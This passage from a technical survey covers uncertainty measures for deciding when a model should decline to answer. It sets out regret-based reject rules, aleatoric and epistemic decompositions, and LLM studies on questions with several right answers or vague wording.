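Franc and Paplham turn this view into a decision rule that they call the epistemic reject option. It replaces the full loss of the system's answer, which Chow's rule uses, with the regret, defined as that loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor's answer. The ideal predictor has access to the true distribution but not to the outcome of each case. Declining has a fixed loss, δ.

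If the coin is fair and both predictors say "heads", they are right or wrong together, so the regret is zero. Regret can be negative in a single case, because a well-informed guess can be unlucky, but expected regret is never negative.

The system can't calculate its true regret without the true distribution. A Bayesian system instead weights many candidate distributions by their probability given the training data. Let p_θ be the candidate distribution of answers labeled θ, and let p̄ be the weighted average of all the candidates. The system calculates its regret as if each candidate in turn were the truth, then averages the results with the same weights to get the expected regret, E.

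Franc and Paplham prove that the system does best under this loss if it picks the answer with the lowest expected loss under p̄ and gives it only when E is at most δ. The ideal predictor's loss doesn't depend on the system's answer, so the answer with the lowest expected loss also has the lowest expected regret. The rest of the proof follows Chow's reasoning, with regret in place of loss. The system picks the same answers as under Chow's rule and differs only in when it gives them.

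Under log loss, the system's best forecast is p̄ and the ideal predictor's is p_θ. If θ is the truth, the expected regret is

Σ p_θ (−ln p̄ + ln p_θ) = Σ p_θ ln(p_θ/p̄)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the candidate and the average. Its average over the candidates is the mutual information between the answer and θ, which is the average amount by which learning the true distribution would reduce the answer's entropy.

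Under squared loss, the system replies with the overall mean, m̄, and the ideal predictor replies with m_θ, the mean under the true candidate. Both expected losses include the variance under θ, so subtracting the ideal predictor's loss from the system's leaves (m̄ − m_θ)². Averaging this over candidates gives the variance of their means. Researchers already used mutual information and this variance to measure ignorance, and by the theorem, each is the best possible score for a particular task.

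Franc and Paplham tested the rule on simulated data, where they could calculate everything exactly. The system had to learn a cubic curve from noisy points, and the amount of noise varied along the curve. At every training-set size, ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest regret, averaged over 3,000 trials. Total uncertainty did almost as well when data were scarce, because most of it then came from ignorance. With more data, it ranked inputs mainly by their noise. The simulated system was given the curve's cubic form and the exact noise level at each point, which a real system would not have.

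### Total, aleatoric and epistemic parts

The same reasoning splits the uncertainty under any of these losses into two parts. Total uncertainty is the Bayes risk under the average distribution p̄. The aleatoric part is the average of the candidates' Bayes risks, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part. The epistemic part can't be negative, because a Bayes risk is a concave function of the probabilities. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* that any concave measure splits this way.

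Hofman and colleagues give the formulas for three losses. "Average" here means the average over candidates:

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −Σ p̄ ln p̄ | Average of −Σ p_θ ln p_θ | Average of Σ p_θ ln(p_θ/p̄) |
| Brier | 1 − Σ p̄² | Average of 1 − Σ p_θ² | Average of Σ (p_θ − p̄)² |
| Zero-one | 1 − max p̄ | Average of 1 − max p_θ | Average of max p_θ, minus max p̄ |

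In practice, an ensemble of separately trained models often stands in for the candidates. Take an ensemble of two models and a question with two possible answers. Each cell below gives the total, then its aleatoric and epistemic parts in that order:

| The two models' probabilities | Log | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.693 = 0 + 0.693 | 0.5 = 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 = 0 + 0.5 |
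| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 = 0.693 + 0 | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.562 = 0.499 + 0.063 | 0.375 = 0.330 + 0.045 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |

In the top row, the two models are certain of opposite answers. In the middle row, both rate the two answers as equally likely. Both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5), so any measure computed from the average has the same value for both. A system that declines when the epistemic part exceeds 0.1 would decline in the first case and answer in the second.

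In the bottom row, the models disagree about how likely the first answer is, but both prefer it. Finding out which model is right would change the forecast from 75% to either 90% or 60%, so the regret is positive under log and Brier loss. The system would still give the same answer, so under zero-one loss the regret is zero and the system should answer for any value of δ.

The same is true when every candidate ranks the same answer first but gives it a low probability. Suppose every candidate gives 20% to one answer and at most 10% to any other. The expected regret under zero-one loss is zero, so the system will give that answer even though it has an 80% probability of being wrong under every candidate.

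### Whether the cause of an error matters

The obvious objection is that a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not a better model could have avoided it. Hofman and colleagues prove a theorem about the best order in which to decline questions, and they conclude from it that total uncertainty is the right score for lowering the average loss on answered questions. They warn that using only the aleatoric or only the epistemic part can mislead, and they question the common practice of judging epistemic measures by risk–coverage curves.

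Two questions with the following expected losses show the conflict:

| | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Question 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With zero-one loss for answers and a loss of 0.3 for declining, Chow's rule declines question 1 and answers question 2. The epistemic rule with δ = 0.1 answers question 1 and declines question 2. The user gets one answer either way, and it has a 47% chance of being wrong under the epistemic rule and a 25% chance under Chow's.

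Which rule is better depends on what happens after the system declines. Adding the ideal predictor's loss to both options in Franc and Paplham's scheme changes no decisions, because both get worse by the same amount. Answering then incurs its full loss, and declining incurs δ plus the ideal predictor's loss. The epistemic reject option is therefore Chow's rule for a system that passes declined questions to the ideal predictor, with an extra loss of δ each time.

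With a fee of 0.1, passing on question 1 has an expected loss of 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, which is worse than the 0.47 from answering. Passing on question 2 has an expected loss of 0.15, which is better than the 0.25 from answering. So the epistemic rule makes sense for a hospital system that can refer hard cases to a specialist, but less sense for a user who has nobody else to ask and will do nothing. If a drug has a 47% chance of harming a patient, the patient may well prefer to go without it, even if no specialist could give a better estimate.

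### A rule with two budgets

Some operators care about both the total loss and the avoidable part. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, consider one who sets a limit on selective risk and another on the average regret of the answered questions, and who wants to answer as many questions as possible within both limits. They prove that the best rule is to answer when

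(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ

where A and E are the question's true aleatoric and epistemic parts, τ is a threshold, and λ is a weight between 1/2 and 1. If λ is 1/2, the score is half the total uncertainty, so the order is the same as under Chow's rule. If λ is 1, only the epistemic part counts.

The aleatoric part never gets more weight than the epistemic part because it uses up only one of the two budgets. The proof assigns a price u to each unit of risk and v to each unit of regret, on a scale where answering one more question is worth 1. A question is then worth answering if

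u(A + E) + vE ≤ 1

Collecting terms gives a weight of u on A and u + v on E. Dividing both by 2u + v makes the weights add up to 1, so λ = (u + v)/(2u + v). If the regret limit has no effect, v is zero and λ is 1/2. If the risk limit has no effect, u is zero and λ is 1.

An operator would answer question 2 above before question 1 if λ is below 0.69, and question 1 first if it is higher. The dispute between total and epistemic uncertainty is then about how tightly to limit each kind of loss.

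The theorem assumes that no large group of questions has the same regret. Such ties are common under zero-one loss, because regret is zero whenever the system and the ideal predictor give the same answer. The best rule may then have to answer a random share of the tied questions.

### Tests on images with many human labels

Most datasets give one correct label per item, which isn't enough to calculate regret. Paplhám and colleagues used images that many people had labelled and treated the share of people who chose each label as the true distribution. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. The eight DCIC collections cover subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL consists of people's guesses at the ages of faces.

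They compared 14 ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty. They ranked them by how well each identified the images with high regret, then by performance on three other tasks. These are the correlations with the regret ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Task | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining in order to lower risk | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
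| Detecting unfamiliar images | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Choosing which images to label next | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

Researchers often test epistemic measures by how well they detect unfamiliar images, but success at that task is a poor predictor of regret. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation is 0.18 for unfamiliar images that resemble the training set and 0.04 for very different ones. The advantage of log loss in Hofman and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence for using mutual information to decide when a model should decline to answer.

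The close agreement in the top row comes from the data. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the models' loss, and the images with the highest total loss were nearly always those with the highest regret, so a score that found one group also found the other.

The agreement weakened when Paplhám and colleagues trained models on the full spread of human labels rather than one label per image. On the DCIC collections, regret then made up a median of 37% of the loss instead of 59%, and its correlation with total loss fell from 0.95 to 0.76. On one collection of tree photographs, the correlation between the two rankings of methods was only 0.25, although repeated training runs still gave similar regret rankings. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining loss is unavoidable, so the choice between total and epistemic uncertainty should matter more.

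In principle, a system with separate estimates of A and E could use the weighted sum to satisfy any pair of budgets. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-offs, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. They focused on two collections where risk and regret clearly differed, one of which was the tree photographs. Even with weights picked on the test data, combining a method's two estimates typically shrank this gap by only 4% and 9% compared with using the better estimate alone, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. The weighted sum is the right target, but current estimates of A and E are too poor for it to help much.

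The results in the table use log loss, except those for the age data, which use absolute error. Regret depends heavily on the choice of loss. Suppose 90% of people say that a photograph shows a cat, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. The regret is 0.29 nats under log loss, 0.245 under Brier loss and zero under zero-one loss. On CIFAR-10H, rankings of the methods by regret under different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44.

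All of these tests used image or age predictors. They also measured regret against an ideal predictor of any kind, so the regret includes errors from poor model design or training as well as from missing data.

### Objections to the split itself

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the two terms have too many meanings to be useful. Researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" to mean the fall in entropy after unlimited new data, the entropy of a model's parameters, and mutual information, which are equal only in special cases. According to Bickford Smith and colleagues, mutual information is at best an estimate of that fall in entropy. It is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so it can be badly wrong when the model has seen little data.

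Mutual information can greatly underestimate how much uncertainty more data would remove. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees ten heads in a row. It now gives heads a probability of 11/12, and the entropy of its forecast is 0.287 nats. The mutual information, its estimate of the epistemic part, is only 0.035 nats. If the coin has two heads, more tosses would eventually remove all 0.287 nats, about eight times the estimate. Bickford Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in published experiments with small datasets, where assuming that all the uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate than using mutual information.

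One proposal is to measure reducible uncertainty as the expected fall in uncertainty from a specified batch of new data. Someone must first choose a loss, a learning method and a plan for collecting the data, which together determine how much uncertainty is reducible.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows why the plan matters with an example of two machines. The first prints 0 or 1 at random each time. The second always prints the same digit, chosen by a fair coin toss when the machine was built. A model trained only on the first machine's output learns nothing about the second, however much data it sees. Its mutual information for the second machine's digit stays at 0.693 nats, but seeing that digit once would reduce it to zero.

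Epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as the part that more training data would remove, and the standard measure of it is mutual information. All of the second machine's uncertainty is epistemic by that measure, but none of it is by the definition. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both. He distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data would remove from ignorance that only data from another source would remove.

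Other critics object to how mutual information behaves. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) draws on work by Wimmer and colleagues (2023) to list several conditions that mutual information fails to meet. One is that the measure should be highest under complete ignorance. Before any tosses, the Bayesian learner above has a mutual information of 0.193 nats. Someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails has 0.693 nats, despite knowing more about the coin.

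Another condition is that the measure should not change when every model's probability for an answer shifts by the same amount. Mutual information fails this condition, because it is 0.020 nats for two models that give an answer probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.075 nats for two that give it 0.8 and 1. The paper recommends the variance of each answer's probability across models, which is 0.01 in both cases. The sum of this variance over the possible answers is the epistemic part of the uncertainty under Brier loss.

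### Replies to the objections

Franc and Paplham reply that these conditions may not suit the task of deciding when to decline. Mutual information is the best score for minimizing regret under log loss, whether or not it meets them. The person who knows the coin has two heads or two tails does have more to gain from inspecting it, because the inspection would settle every future toss. Someone who thinks any bias is possible may find that the coin is nearly fair and gain little.

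A system can also decide to decline without knowing how much uncertainty further training would remove. For Young's second machine, the expected regret is 0.693 nats, so a system with a small δ should decline, whatever we call its uncertainty. In the ten-heads example, the forecast's regret is −ln(11/12), or 0.087 nats, if the coin has two heads. The estimate of 0.035 is still too low, but by much less than when the target was 0.287. The estimate averages over all the biases the learner still considers possible, so it will be right on average if the learner's beliefs are sound.

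Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, try to avoid the dispute over definitions by deriving the measures from a choice of model and loss. They split an expected loss into the models' average entropy, the disagreement among the models, and a "grounding" term for the gap between the models and reality. The first two are the usual aleatoric and epistemic parts, and the third cannot be calculated from the models' predictions alone. They also cite Sale and colleagues (2026), who defend the aleatoric-epistemic distinction and blame its apparent failures on particular mathematical frameworks. The criticism has changed little in practice so far, and splitting entropy into these two parts is still standard, according to *probly* (2026), a paper on the software library that Paplhám and colleagues used.

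### What disagreement between models can miss

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are harder to defend than the concept. Young considers models that learn across many such problems until they forecast as well as their data allow. Each would correctly forecast 50% for the second machine, because it has no information about it. The ensemble then looks like the middle row of the three-pair table, with an estimated epistemic part of zero, although the true value is 0.693. A system that declined only when its models disagreed would therefore answer despite having no information. In Young's experiments, disagreement fell about a thousandfold while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed the same. He also proves that when models fit a single dataset exactly, their disagreement can instead reflect the random settings from which training started.

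A finite ensemble also cannot produce some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Suppose two models give an answer an average probability of 95%. They disagree most if one gives it 100% and the other 90%, and even then only 0.036 of the 0.199 nats of total uncertainty is epistemic. With twenty models, nineteen could be certain of the answer and one certain that it is wrong, which would make all 0.199 nats epistemic. Christensen and colleagues use this limit to help explain why measured epistemic uncertainty shrinks as models grow larger and more confident, and they find that bigger ensembles reduce the problem.

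Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call current methods for estimating a model's ignorance fundamentally incomplete. They retrained models on many datasets from a known source and found that the methods captured only part of the variation between the retrained models and none of the error the models shared.

Walha and colleagues argue that ensembles of large language models require too much computation to be feasible. They keep a single model and vary the question instead, adding clarifications that spell out its possible meanings. For example, the question "Who has won the most World Series?" could be about teams or players. The model always answers the New York Yankees when the question is clarified to mean teams, and Yogi Berra when it is clarified to mean players. If the two readings are equally likely, the mutual information is 0.693 nats, the same as for the two models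 that contradicted each other. But here it measures the ambiguity of the question, so Walha and colleagues label it aleatoric and treat the uncertainty that remains within each reading as epistemic.

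## Questions with several right answers

To decline only when it doesn't know the answer, a system has to distinguish ignorance from ambiguity, usually using only one model's answer distribution. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that this distribution is a good indicator of ignorance when every question has one right answer, but an unreliable one when some questions have several.

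They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers, p*, and the model's, p:

Σ p* ln(p*/p)

This is the model's actual regret under log loss, which mutual information only estimates.

### What a single right answer guarantees

If only one answer is right, p* gives it a probability of 1, and the epistemic uncertainty is −ln of the probability that the model gives it. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. For example, the model's distribution over three answers to the Suez question has an entropy of 0.90 nats, so none of them can have a probability above about 0.644. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore at least −ln 0.644, or about 0.44 nats, whichever year is right.

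Low entropy makes low epistemic uncertainty likely but not certain. If the entropy is at most 0.325 nats, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.9. The epistemic uncertainty is then at most 0.11 nats if that answer is right, and at least 2.30 nats if it is wrong. A model with a small average loss can't make many such errors. For example, if its average loss is 0.3 nats and 80% of questions have low entropy, at most 0.3/(0.8 × 2.30), or 16%, of its low-entropy answers can be wrong.

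### Why several right answers remove the guarantee

Any score computed only from a model's distribution p over K answers is the same whether the epistemic uncertainty is zero or large. If the true distribution is exactly p, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the model's least likely answer is the only right one, the epistemic uncertainty is −ln of that answer's probability under p. That probability is at most 1/K, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least ln K. For the Suez distribution, the two values are 0 and 2.30 nats.

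Switching from entropy to Gini impurity or variance doesn't help, because they too are functions of p. But the proof compares extreme cases, and it doesn't show that such scores are uninformative. If nearly all users' questions have one right answer, entropy will still rank most of them sensibly.

The difficulty is that each question's ambiguity is unknown. Tomov and colleagues point out that if every question were known to have evenly balanced right answers, a designer could use entropy in reverse, treating low entropy as the sign of uncertainty. If the true distribution is 50/50, a model that gives 50/50 has no epistemic uncertainty, while one that gives 90/10 has lower entropy but 0.51 nats of epistemic uncertainty.

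Mutual information across an ensemble has the same weakness. It can't exceed the entropy of the ensemble's average forecast, so with one right answer, high mutual information implies high entropy and therefore high epistemic uncertainty. With several right answers, the last step fails. Suppose that two models have to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, and one always answers Elsa and the other Anna. Their mutual information is 0.69 nats, the highest possible for two answers. If the true distribution is half Elsa and half Anna, their average forecast is perfect. (Each model alone is far from the truth, so mutual information would be a fair warning if the system used only one of them.)

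### True distributions from Wikipedia

To test whether this matters in practice, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known distributions of right answers. They reworded the questions in two datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, so that each asks for exactly one answer. They estimated the true distribution for each question by counting how often each answer appears as a fact in English Wikipedia.

For each question, a model picked a keyword, such as the title of a film. A search over 65 million short passages found those that contained both the keyword and a candidate answer. Another model then checked whether each passage stated the fact, since a passage can mention Steve Jobs and Apple without stating that he founded the company. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the true distribution is taken to be 0.67 and 0.33. The resulting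 datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

They tested three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a basic version and one tuned to follow instructions. They drew 30 samples per question to estimate the answer distribution. The ensemble combined the three models. They also trained probes, small predictors that use a model's internal activity, to estimate epistemic uncertainty before the model answered. Each figure below is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. A random score would get 0.5.

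| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Every method did much worse on most models when questions could have several right answers. The probes did slightly better than the other two scores on MAQA\*, but none of them got above 0.65.

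The gap between TriviaQA and MAQA\* was wider for larger models. For Google's Gemma 3, semantic entropy scored 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.69 on MAQA\* with 1 billion parameters, but 0.93 and 0.52 with 27 billion. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model has often learned none of the right answers and produces various wrong ones, so its entropy does reflect a lack of knowledge. They suggest that the entropy of a large model instead reflects variation among the several right answers it has learned.

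### Counts as a standard of truth

The weak point of these results is the claim that Wikipedia counts are the right target. The counts measure how often people write about each answer, but Elsa and Anna are equally correct. A model that always answers Elsa is never wrong, yet its epistemic uncertainty by this standard is about 0.9 nats (using the probability of 0.01 that Tomov and colleagues assign to answers missing from the samples). A model would get the same score on a question with one right answer if it gave that answer only about 40% of the time.

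This penalty probably explains some of the poor scores. On most questions, tuned models gave the same answer nearly every time, so their entropy was almost zero. Where other answers were also right, this made their measured epistemic uncertainty high. The penalty can't explain all of the poor scores, because the base versions varied their answers more and scored about as badly on MAQA\*.

Tomov and colleagues defend the counts by arguing that a model trained on unlimited text would reproduce the frequencies in that text. They concede that nobody has shown language models approach these particular frequencies. They repeated the count on two other collections of text and got similar distributions. When they allowed for uncertainty in the counts, the scores got slightly worse. These checks show that the counts are stable, but someone who wants a valid answer has no reason to care about the ratio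 between them.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that generates cases from a set of hidden factors and describes each case in a memo that leaves some factors out. Because the researchers know the program, they can calculate the exact probability of each outcome given the memo instead of estimating it. One memo, for example, describes a theoretical paper whose chance of acceptance by a journal is 0.860. This gives a firm standard for epistemic uncertainty, but each of these questions has only one right answer, since the paper will be either accepted or rejected, whereas the question about the princesses has two.

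### Knowledge gaps, variety and vague wording

"Aleatoric uncertainty" covers both the *Frozen* question, which is clear and has two right answers, and the Wimbledon question, which doesn't specify which champion the asker means. Several 2026 studies test these cases separately.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, using 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several, and one is too vague to answer because it omits a necessary detail. For instance, a question about an officially recognized Indian language spoken in the Jammu region becomes a question about a language spoken in "that region". Human annotators checked every question. Any of the right answers counted as correct on questions with several, and only a request for clarification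 or a refusal counted as correct on the vague questions.

The figures below give each score's improvement as a share of the improvement from a perfect ranking, averaged over the five models. The vague questions are always mixed with questions the system should answer, because a good score has to distinguish the two.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | String probability | Model's stated confidence |
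|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Several right answers | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| One right answer, plus vague | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All three kinds | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Having several right answers to a question raises the uncertainty score of each one. If a model knows N equally good answers and gives each with probability 1/N, the negative log-probability of any of them is ln N, which looks like a gap in its knowledge. Vague wording leaves scores too low. The models usually picked one interpretation of a vague question and stuck to it, so their scores were lower than on questions they got wrong. A higher threshold would let the system name a princess, but it would also let through more guesses about "that region". A lower threshold would have the opposite effect.

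The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the vague questions, and three of the five never did. Their instructions to reply in one sentence and provide only the answer probably contributed.

Two of the smaller models were partial exceptions. Of the 16 scores, 4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 7 for Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly better on questions with several right answers than on questions with one. This may be because these models have often learned only one of the answers and keep giving it. The scores dropped more for the larger models. Semantic entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.24 for Llama 3.3, and a count of distinct answers fell from 0.34 to −0.03 for GPT-5.6, slightly worse than chance.

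Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, try to measure each source directly by varying one thing at a time. For ambiguity, they give the model five paraphrases of a question. For missing knowledge, they fine-tune five copies of the model with different random seeds and compare their answers. For randomness in sampling, they ask the same model the same question five times. In each case the score is the semantic entropy of the answers. These are the AUROC figures for predicting wrong answers on TriviaQA:

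| Model | Paraphrases | Fine-tuned copies | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The score meant to detect missing knowledge was no better than chance on a set of trivia questions. Copies of one model have mostly the same knowledge and gaps, so they may have made the same mistakes. The paraphrase score is also hard to interpret as a measure of ambiguity. A faithful paraphrase of an ambiguous question is just as ambiguous, and a model can answer paraphrases of a clear question differently because it lacks the knowledge to answer it. One example question, about which Lloyd Webber musical had its US premiere on a particular date, is clear but has an "input uncertainty" of 0.72.

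Comparing entirely different models doesn't reliably help either. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), disagreement between models predicted errors on AmbigQA with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.52 for four of the five models tested.

If the answers can't reveal ambiguity, a system could estimate it separately. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, 2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a question was ambiguous and used its output to adjust how they interpreted an uncertainty score. For semantic entropy with Qwen3 14B, this raised the share achieved of the improvement a perfect uncertainty score would give from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA.

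Some of this gain may have little to do with ambiguity. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues replaced the classifier's predictions with the actual ambiguity labels, the figures rose only to 0.47 and 0.67. The team suggests that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The classifier may also have picked up other signs that an answer was wrong. The team chose its settings on the same questions it used for these results, which would also inflate the gain.

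### Naming a princess in *Frozen*

Defenders of the loss-based view can reply that the *Frozen* question isn't a hard case. If a model's samples split evenly between Elsa and Anna, the usual uncertainty scores are high. But if any valid answer earns full credit, both answers have a loss of zero, and so does the best response. Chow's rule would therefore have the system answer, however small the loss from declining. The regret is also zero, so a rule based only on ignorance would make the same decision.

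The error lies in treating the shares as the chance that each answer is right. That is reasonable if exactly one answer is right, because the chances must then add up to 1. With several right answers, each can be right with certainty. Let V be the set of valid answers. The expected loss of answer a is

1 − P(a is in V)

whereas top-answer error assumes that a is right only if it matches one reference answer drawn from the model's own distribution. When that reference is Anna, a reply of Elsa counts as an error. Entropy and Gini impurity rest on the same assumption, because log loss and Brier loss score a forecast against a single outcome.

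The two approaches can differ when some samples are wrong. Suppose the shares are 0.45 for Elsa, 0.35 for Anna and 0.2 for Olaf, who is an invalid answer because he is a snowman. The top-answer error is 0.55, even though "Elsa" is correct. A chatbot that shows one random sample has a 0.2 chance of error, the share of samples that are invalid.

This reply doesn't apply to ambiguous wording. Someone who asks who won Wimbledon usually has either the men's or the women's champion in mind, and the other name is wrong for that person. On the loss-based view, a model should therefore answer when a question has several right answers, but decline or ask for clarification when the wording is ambiguous. The term "aleatoric uncertainty" covers both cases.

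Applying the rule is harder, because the system has to estimate the chance that an answer is valid. The shares can't provide that estimate, since an even split between Elsa and Anna looks the same as one between 1869 and 1859.

An alternative is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. *Why Don't You Know?* tests this, counting any valid answer as correct. GPT-4.1's stated confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.92 on questions with one right answer, but only 0.63 on questions with several. For Llama 3.3, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.52, barely better than chance.

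The drop may exaggerate the problem. Questions with several right answers should be easier than questions with one, and the three smaller models did get more of them right. But accuracy fell slightly for the two best models, from 95% to 92% for GPT-4.1 and from 88% to 85% for Llama 3.3. This may be because the lists of accepted answers were incomplete, so the judge marked some valid answers wrong. The annotators checked that every listed answer fitted the question, but that check wouldn't reveal missing answers. A model that was rightly confident in an unlisted answer would appear overconfident.

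Training might give a better estimate of validity. Terven and colleagues trained a selector to predict whether an answer was correct, and it could also be trained on questions with several right answers. Tomov and colleagues trained their probes to predict the distance from the Wikipedia counts, not whether the answer was valid, so their results don't show whether this would work.

An approach that takes less computation is to ignore differences between compatible answers. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that two answers can differ in meaning without contradicting each other, and that semantic entropy still counts the difference as uncertainty. For example, Elsa and Anna are both correct answers when a model is asked to name a princess in *Frozen*, but the Suez Canal can't have opened in both 1859 and 1869. A score that counted only contradictions would be zero if the model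 alternated between the princesses and high if it alternated between the years. However, it would also be zero if the model invented a different name each time it was asked for one pupil of an obscure painter, because the painter could have taught them all.

The system could also ask the model several times for all the valid answers and compare the lists. A model that knows both princesses should then give the same list each time. Tomov and colleagues point out that *MAQA* (2024), which introduced one of the two original datasets, required its models to give all the right answers at once. This may explain why it found that entropy and consistency still worked well on questions with several answers. The method is less practical for a question such as "Name a city in France", which has too many right answers to list.

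### Asking what the user meant

When a question's wording is ambiguous, the natural response is to ask the user what they meant. Methods such as Walha and colleagues' detect ambiguity by comparing a model's answers to several clarified versions of the question. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the answers are unnecessary for this and can be misleading. A model that knows only one Wimbledon champion might give the same name for both readings of a question, which hides the ambiguity. It might also give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, which suggests ambiguity where there is none.

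One test kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, replacing a large model with a smaller one from the same family lowered the AUROC for detecting ambiguity by up to 4.2 points, although the questions were just as ambiguous.

Their own method does not use answers. A model lists possible clarifications of the question, groups those that express the same interpretation and, in one version, estimates how likely each interpretation is. The score is the entropy over interpretations. Averaged over three datasets, its AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions was 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best answer-based method, and it used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. On AmbigQA alone, both scored 0.67.

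An AUROC of 0.63 is low for a system that interrupts people, because it would often ask for clarification of clear questions and miss ambiguous ones. Nahum and colleagues also tested using their scores to decide when to ask, and final accuracy improved only modestly over the best alternatives. They explicitly excluded clear questions with several valid answers. For the *Frozen* question, asking "Which princess do you mean?" would be useless, because the user doesn't mean either one in particular.

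A system also has to choose what to ask. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) divides the uncertainty among the words of the question, which could direct a follow-up to the phrase responsible for most of it. *CLAIM* (2026) asks for clarification when several models' answers have high entropy. Several models may interpret a question in different ways where a single model would stick to one, but they may also disagree because some of them lack the facts needed to answer, and then clarification won't help.

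### Testing whether earlier answers sway later ones

In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed a test for questions with several right answers. The system draws an answer from the model, adds it to the prompt as a possible answer and submits the question again. The suggestion should not affect the output of a model that has learned the right answers, but a model that hasn't should tend to repeat it.

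The score is the mutual information between the earlier answer and the later one, which is a different quantity from the mutual information of an ensemble. If p(b|a) is the probability of answering b after seeing a, it is

Σ p(a) p(b|a) ln(p(b|a)/p(b))

where p(b) is the overall share of b among the later answers. Suppose that a model's first answers split evenly between Elsa and Anna, and that the second answers split evenly whichever name the prompt contains. Every ratio inside the logarithm is 1, so the score is zero. If another model splits evenly between 1869 and 1859 but repeats the suggested year 90% of the time, the score is 0.37 nats. Both models have the same answer distribution, but the test separates them. Tomov and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because the test uses the model's reaction to a changed prompt as well as its original distribution.

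Using mutual information as the score also has a mathematical justification. If the right answers to a repeated question are independent of earlier answers, the true joint distribution of two answers is a product of two separate distributions. Mutual information is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's joint distribution and any such product. A high score therefore proves that the model's joint distribution is far from the true one. The model can still be wrong when the score is low, because it can consistently give the same wrong answer.

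The results have been disappointing. In Tomov and colleagues' tests, the method scored 0.53–0.60 on MAQA\* and 0.56–0.66 on AmbigQA\*, about the same as semantic entropy. Staliūnaitė and colleagues, using Qwen3 14B, found that it achieved only 1.4% of the improvement a perfect ranking would give on AmbigQA, compared with 42% for semantic entropy. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the method to computer programs and treats zero mutual information as a sign that the code is probably correct, but programs, unlike facts about films, can be tested against a specification.

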